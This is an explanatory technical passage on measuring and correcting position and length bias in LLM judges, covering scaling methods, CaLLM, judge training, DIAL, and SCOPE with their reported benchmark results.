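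Errors that vary with the wording partly cancel when scores are averaged. Averaging the scores from all five wordings gave correlations of 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default. Taking the majority score gave correlations of up to 0.63, but this excludes responses with no majority score, which are probably the hardest to judge. Subasic and colleagues did not test whether combining five runs of a single wording gives similar gains, so some of the improvement may come from repetition.

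### Does balance improve agreement or only accompany it?

*Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments* tested small judges on pairwise comparisons and found that the wording of the instructions made a much larger difference. Agreement with people peaked when the judge's verdicts were split evenly between A and B, so the paper used a method called ZEPO to search for instructions that produce a balanced split. In each round, GPT-3.5 writes five paraphrases of the instructions, the judge tries each on the same unlabelled pairs, and the paraphrase with the share of A verdicts closest to half becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops after five rounds.

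Some of the original instructions were badly unbalanced. With the one for fluency, the judge gave the same letter about 92% of the time, and after the search the split was within 2 points of even. On the News Room summaries, the researchers also combined the search with order swapping. These are the Spearman correlations for Llama-3-8B:

| | Coherence | Relevance | Informativeness | Fluency | Average |
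|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Balanced instruction | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Original, with swapping | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Balanced, with swapping | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Swapping alone helped more than rewording alone. The balanced instruction added 0.08 to the average without swapping but only 0.03 with it, and that 0.03 came from coherence and informativeness. Much of the benefit of rewording therefore seems to come from reducing the position bias that swapping also removes, and to that extent better balance causes better agreement.

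But balance cannot be the whole explanation. On SummEval, swapping brought the share of A verdicts much closer to half for every wording, yet the correlation with human coherence ratings still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across wordings. Some wordings must have helped the judge assess the summaries themselves.

A judge's choices can also be more balanced because the instruction is clearer. Suppose A and B are each the better response half the time, and the judge always adds 1 to the log-odds of A. With a clear instruction, the evidence adds 2 to the log-odds of the better response, so the log-odds of A are 3 when A is better and −1 when B is. The judge is always right and chooses A half the time. With a confusing instruction, the evidence adds only 0.5, so the log-odds of A are 1.5 and 0.5. The judge now always chooses A and is right half the time. Its bias is the same in both cases, but its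 choices are more balanced under the clear instruction because the evidence is stronger.

A developer could tell the two explanations apart by setting each wording's threshold at its median probability of A, which balances the verdicts without changing the words. If only balance mattered, the verdicts from all the wordings would then match people's judgments about equally well.

If a judge's choices on shuffled pairs split very unevenly between the first and second response, that is a good reason to reject the instruction, and checking for this requires no human labels. An even split is much weaker evidence for an instruction, because a judge that picks at random, or always picks the longer response, also produces one. Choosing between two instructions that both produce even splits requires human labels.

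## Correcting the judge with human labels

An unbiased judge should choose the same response when the two responses swap places, so a developer can measure position bias without knowing which response is better. Length bias cannot be measured this way because people may also prefer long answers, and a developer cannot tell from the judge's comparisons alone how much of its preference people share.

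### Why comparisons cannot separate length bias from quality

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for the usual statistical model of a judge. The log-odds that the judge prefers response 1, shown first, to response 2 are

θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ,

where θ is a response's quality, x is 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, c is the judge's liking for length, and κ is its preference for the first position. Add any number to the quality of every long response and subtract the same number from c, and all the log-odds stay the same.

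Suppose that, with position removed, the judge favours a long response over a short one by 1.5. These explanations fit equally well:

| Liking for length, c | Quality of the long response minus the short one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the short response is actually better. Comparing both responses with others doesn't help identify the right explanation, because all three predict the same result for every comparison.

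Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of comparisons from four open judges. They varied c, refitted the quality scores each time, and found that the fit stayed the same to four decimal places, whether a set had 240 comparisons or 6,320.

Position is different because a developer can change it without changing the response. *DIAL* shows that judging a pair in both orders is not always necessary. Suppose a judge compares response 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 1, always seeing the first-named response first. When the three log-odds are added, the quality differences cancel and leave 3κ, where κ is the position bias. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, which cannot form such a loop, so the developer needs to randomize the order or make a second call with the order reversed.

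Correcting for length without human labels requires an assumption, usually that long responses are no better than short ones on average. The correction then treats any advantage the judge gives long responses as bias. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this helped when length and quality were weakly correlated and did harm when the correlation was above about 0.45, though that threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 in different set-ups.

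On the SummEval news summaries, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 43% of the best summaries with the correction, down from 52% without it. The correction worked much better on factual answers that the researchers had padded at random, which made length unrelated to quality. It raised the share of the five best answers found by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges, but made no difference for most of the stronger ones. Judging each pair in both orders and taking a majority vote did not help the cheap judges, because swapping the order does not remove length bias.

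A third test used human labels from LLMBar, which contains pairs in which the worse answer often looks better. On one subset, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, while people did so 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues fitted a correction for length and formatting to the human labels, and the judge's agreement with those labels rose from 58% to 86%. The test confirms that the judge's preference for longer answers was a mistake on these pairs, but always choosing the shorter answer, without using the judge at all, would have scored about 87%.

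### Two ways to find out

One solution is to write each answer twice, once briefly and once with elaboration that adds no content. When the judge compares the two versions, their quality cancels and the log-odds are c + κ. Xu and colleagues could measure c this way in every set they tried, without human labels. The method assumes that people don't care about the elaboration. If they like it, some of the measured bias is a preference that people share.

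The other solution is to test the correction on a few trusted labels, from people or a strong judge, and use it only if the corrected scores agree with the labels at least as often as the uncorrected scores do. Xu and colleagues tried this on 60 sets of responses. With 10 or more labels, no correction passed when length was a real sign of quality. But only 34% of the useful corrections passed with 10 labels, and 59% with 40.

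### Temperature, Platt and isotonic scaling

With more labels, a developer can fit a curve that maps the judge's probabilities to human preferences. The three standard methods differ mainly in how flexible the curve is.

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, T. The developer chooses the T that minimizes log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the judge's scaled probability for the label that people chose. Halving an overconfident judge's log-odds, as in the earlier example, is temperature scaling with T = 2.

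Platt scaling multiplies the judge's log-odds by a number a and adds a number b, both fitted to human labels. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.7, log-odds of 1 become −0.2, so the verdict changes from A to B. The verdict is now A only if the original log-odds are above 1.4. Batch calibration also uses labels to choose a threshold when its strength parameter is learned.

Isotonic regression fits a step curve that never falls. Suppose a judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 on five pairs, and people choose B, A, B, A and A. The second and third labels would make the curve fall, so the method averages them, and the corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A curve this flexible can overfit when there are few labels, as it does here by assigning probabilities of 0 and 1.

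Temperature scaling can make a judge's confidence more accurate, but it cannot raise the judge's agreement with people because it leaves every two-way label unchanged. Platt scaling (with a positive slope a) and isotonic regression can change labels, but only by moving the single threshold that separates them. None of the three methods can fix a preference for long answers, because they apply the same correction to any two pairs with the same probability, regardless of response length.

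Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, compared temperature scaling with several methods that need no labels. Their test set had 1,000 pairs. The reference labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged each pair ten times while playing different people, so the results show agreement with another model. In the table, agreement is with the majority of the ten votes, in percent, and error is the mean squared error against the share of votes:

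| Method | Gemma-2-9B, agreement | Gemma-2-9B, error | Qwen-2.5-7B, agreement | Qwen-2.5-7B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 77.7 | 0.126 | 67.2 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 78.9 | 0.107 | 72.4 | 0.157 |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 79.2 | 0.122 | 72.5 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities | 80.7 | 0.116 | 73.8 | 0.178 |
| With contextual calibration | 77.5 | 0.138 | 76.3 | 0.155 |
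| With batch calibration | 81.0 | 0.115 | 74.0 | 0.180 |
| With temperature scaling | 80.7 | 0.084 | 74.0 | 0.117 |

Temperature scaling reduced the error by 28% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen. Scaling should leave agreement unchanged, as it did for Gemma, so it cannot explain why Qwen's agreement rose by about two pairs in 1,000.

Before any correction, token probabilities gave higher agreement than 30 samples or stated confidence, and used a fraction of the compute that sampling did. Stated confidence had the lower error if the judge reasoned first. Batch calibration barely changed either judge, and contextual calibration helped one and hurt the other by similar amounts.

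Checking that a new threshold helps can take more labels than fitting it, unless the developer labels only the pairs whose verdict changed. Suppose 10% of verdicts change and people agree with 60% of the new ones, so the judge's agreement with people rises by 2 points. The developer can measure that gain with a standard error of about 1 point by labeling either 1,000 randomly chosen pairs or about 100 pairs whose verdict changed.

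### CaLLM: different corrections for different pairs

To correct a preference for long answers, a method has to know something about the responses as well as the judge's probability. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* presents such a method, CaLLM, published in October 2026. It works as follows:

1. The judge sees each pair once and states its confidence that the first response is better.
2. A language model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The method subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
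3. A program called MCGrad receives these numbers, the judge's confidence and the human labels. It builds decision trees that find groups of pairs where the confidence is too high or too low, and corrects it there.

Users don't have to specify the judge's biases in advance. If the judge is overconfident about long answers and the embeddings reflect length, the trees can identify those answers as a group.

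*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* also proves that accuracy should rise if the corrected probabilities are accurate enough within groups. Suppose a correction raises the probability of A from 0.4 to 0.6 on each of 100 pairs. If people prefer A in 60 of them, changing all 100 verdicts from B to A makes 60 right instead of 40.

The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta. The researchers fitted each method on four-fifths of a dataset and tested it on the rest, never splitting a prompt between the two. These are the accuracies in percent:

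| Dataset | Labelled pairs used for fitting | Raw judge | Best of four label-free methods | Platt scaling | CaLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 570 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 81 |
| RewardBench | 2,400 | 86 | 88 | 88 | 93 |
| PPE (votes from users) | 8,200 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 67 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from users) | 43,000 | 63 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| PKU (safety-related prompts) | 59,000 | 63 | 64 | 64 | 69 |
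| Average | | 71.0 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 75.6 |

CaLLM improved on the raw judge by an average of 4.6 points. None of the label-free methods, which included order swapping and CalibraEval, gained more than 2 points on any dataset.

The raw judge may be too low a baseline. Temperature scaling scored 1 to 2 points above it on all five datasets, a gain that scaling alone cannot produce. Some other difference in how the researchers processed the verdicts must explain the gain, and CaLLM may have benefited from it too. CaLLM's average gain over Platt scaling, which used the same labels, was 3.2 points.

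Its effect on confidence was larger. On PKU, a measure of the worst miscalibration in groups defined by length fell from 22.5% to 5.6%. It fell to 2.8% when the researchers also gave the program information about which response was longer and similar information about position and model family.

CaLLM starts from stated confidence, so it works with closed models that don't return token probabilities. The embeddings can come from a separate small model, but this lowered average accuracy by about 1 point. The experiments did not test whether starting from token probabilities would work better.

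### Correcting the judge or learning the preferences?

A reward model learns from responses and human preference labels, and CaLLM has access to both. If people in a dataset tend to prefer a certain style, CaLLM's decision trees can learn to favour that style even if the judge scores it correctly. Some of the gain may therefore come from training a small reward model and combining its predictions with the judge's scores.

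Two other methods used the same labels and the judge's confidence, but sorted the pairs into at most 20 broad groups. They were no more than a point better than Platt scaling on any dataset, so CaLLM's advantage seems to depend on detailed information about how the two responses differ. That information includes which response is longer, which a classifier could usually tell from the embeddings with about 92% accuracy. It may also include tone, topic and signs of a mistake.

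The largest gain, 7 points, was on RewardBench, where many pairs follow a pattern, such as working code paired with buggy code. A program trained on 2,400 of these pairs could learn the pattern. On PKU, the prompts are often unsafe, and the label marks the more helpful response. A judge that prefers the safer response would often be marked wrong, and the trees could learn to reverse its preference. This would correct for the judge using a different criterion from the labels more than for a bias.

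Comparing CaLLM with the same program trained on the embeddings but not the judge's confidence would show how much the judge adds. Training the program on the judge's confidence and each pair's length, position and model family, but no embeddings, would show how much of the gain comes from correcting familiar biases.

Where the gain comes from may not matter to a developer labelling more pairs from the same source, but it does matter when the prompts change, because preferences learned from one dataset may not hold in another. Each of CaLLM's test sets came from the same dataset as its training labels.

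In *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026) train regression models to predict human scores or preferences from the judge's score and written explanation, without changing the judge. The corrected judges consistently beat the original ones on four datasets, by the measures the regressions were trained to improve. Sahoo and colleagues describe the method as suitable when human feedback is limited. Because an explanation contains much information about the response, here too the regression could learn what people like as well as where the judge goes wrong.

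### Training the judge to predict a share of votes

*Judging with Confidence* trains the judge models themselves, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to write out the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer response B.

Two training methods each used 50,000 labels. Supervised training used 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, and the judge learned to state the share of votes for B. Reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one label each. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the label favours B and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when the judge states the true share, because that minimizes the expected squared error.

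On the 1,000 test pairs, agreement with the original token probabilities was 80.7% for Gemma and 73.8% for Qwen. Supervised training raised it to 83.1% and 82.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 87.1% and 85.8%. Reinforcement learning also made Qwen pick the same response in both orders 90% of the time instead of 65%. The researchers conclude that many prompts with one label each are more useful than fewer prompts with ten labels each. But the two groups also used different training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spreading the labels across more prompts.

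A judge's confidence can sometimes be improved without training the model. Gemma's error was 0.084 with temperature scaling, which fits a single number, and 0.097 after supervised training. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest error of the three, 0.076.

Gemini produced both the 50,000 training labels and the test labels, so part of the improvement must come from the judges learning Gemini's preferences. The researchers also tested the trained judges on PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 comparisons, each labelled by three people. The judges agreed with the human majority 69 to 74% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. *Judging with Confidence* does not report PandaLM results for Gemma and Qwen before training, so it is unclear how much training improved their agreement with people.

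### Using human labels to combine judges

*DIAL* combines many judges' comparisons with a few human ones to rank models. It first estimates and removes each judge's position bias. Then it finds the ranking scores that the judges share and uses the human comparisons to adjust those scores.

The method can need far fewer human labels because it has less to estimate. Ranking 20 models from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 differences in quality. If people's scores equal the judges' shared scores multiplied by some number, only that number is unknown, and the expected error from limited labels is 19 times smaller. But in this simplest version, human labels can change the size of the gaps between models but not their order, unless the number is negative. A more flexible version also uses the human comparisons to adjust the shared scores, and gives those comparisons more weight when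 the judges' data fit human preferences poorly.

*DIAL* tested both versions with 21 judges and votes from Chatbot Arena. With human comparisons alone, the ranking method needed 800 to produce usable scores in every trial, because a model that wins all its comparisons gets an infinite score. DIAL gave good rankings with fewer. Once there were 800 comparisons, however, a simpler method did about as well. It ranked the models from human votes and then applied isotonic regression to the judges' scores. The tests measured how well each method ranked models, so they don't show whether DIAL would improve the labels on individual pairs.

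Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested whether a developer with many judges should keep only the most accurate ones. In theory, even a weak judge can be useful. If a judge is right 30% of the time on two-way choices, reversing its verdicts makes them right 70% of the time. Li weighted each judge by its accuracy on labelled pairs, combined their verdicts and then calibrated the result. In tests with 38 to 174 judges, keeping all of them usually gave a lower log loss than keeping the best three, five or ten. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while the top five judges needed more than 300 to do so.

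These losses are suspiciously low. On JudgeBench, the calibrated panel's log loss was 0.016. Each wrong verdict gives the correct label a probability of at most 0.5 and so contributes at least 0.69 to the total before averaging, which means at most 2.3% of verdicts could be wrong. Before calibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of pairs. Calibrating one combined score should not remove nearly all of those errors. It could if almost every correct label was the same, for instance because the data always listed the better response first, since the calibration step would then only have to learn to predict that label. Until someone explains the losses, they are weak evidence that a developer should keep every judge or that 75 labels are enough.

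### Withholding uncertain verdicts

A developer building a preference dataset may not need a label for every pair. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses human labels to decide which of the judge's verdicts to keep. The developer sets a maximum error rate, such as 10%, and the method withholds enough verdicts that the error rate among the rest should not exceed it.

The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities. The closer the average is to 0.5, the less certain the verdict. The developer then tries different cut-offs on the labelled pairs and chooses the one that keeps the most verdicts while satisfying

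errors ≤ αn − 1,

where n is the number of labelled pairs kept and α is the maximum error rate. With α at 0.10, the method can keep 500 verdicts if no more than 49 are wrong. Subtracting 1 allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. It also means that the method needs at least 10 confident verdicts, all of them right, before it can keep any.

Badshah and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks, half to set the cut-off and half to test it, and averaged over 1,000 random splits. This is the percentage of verdicts the method kept with a 10% limit:

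| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4 | 89.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2 | 98.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3 | 93.5 | 58.3 |

The verdicts the method kept had an average error rate of just under 10% in every case. Judging each pair in one order and keeping every verdict gave error rates of 12 to 27%. With a stricter 5% limit on MT-Bench, the method kept only 7.2% of Llama's verdicts and 1.8% of the smallest judge's.

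Only a small part of the improvement came from better verdicts. Combining both orders raised accuracy over a single order in all 12 cases, by an average of 1.5 points, and needed no labels. The rest came from leaving out the verdicts most likely to be wrong, which leaves fewer close calls in the data, as does dropping pairs whose verdict flips.

The limit holds on average if new pairs resemble the labelled ones, so a developer who moves to a new kind of prompt needs new labels. It also applies to the kept verdicts as a whole, so a judge that confidently prefers long answers could be wrong on 20% of the pairs where the longer answer is worse and still have an overall error rate below 10%.
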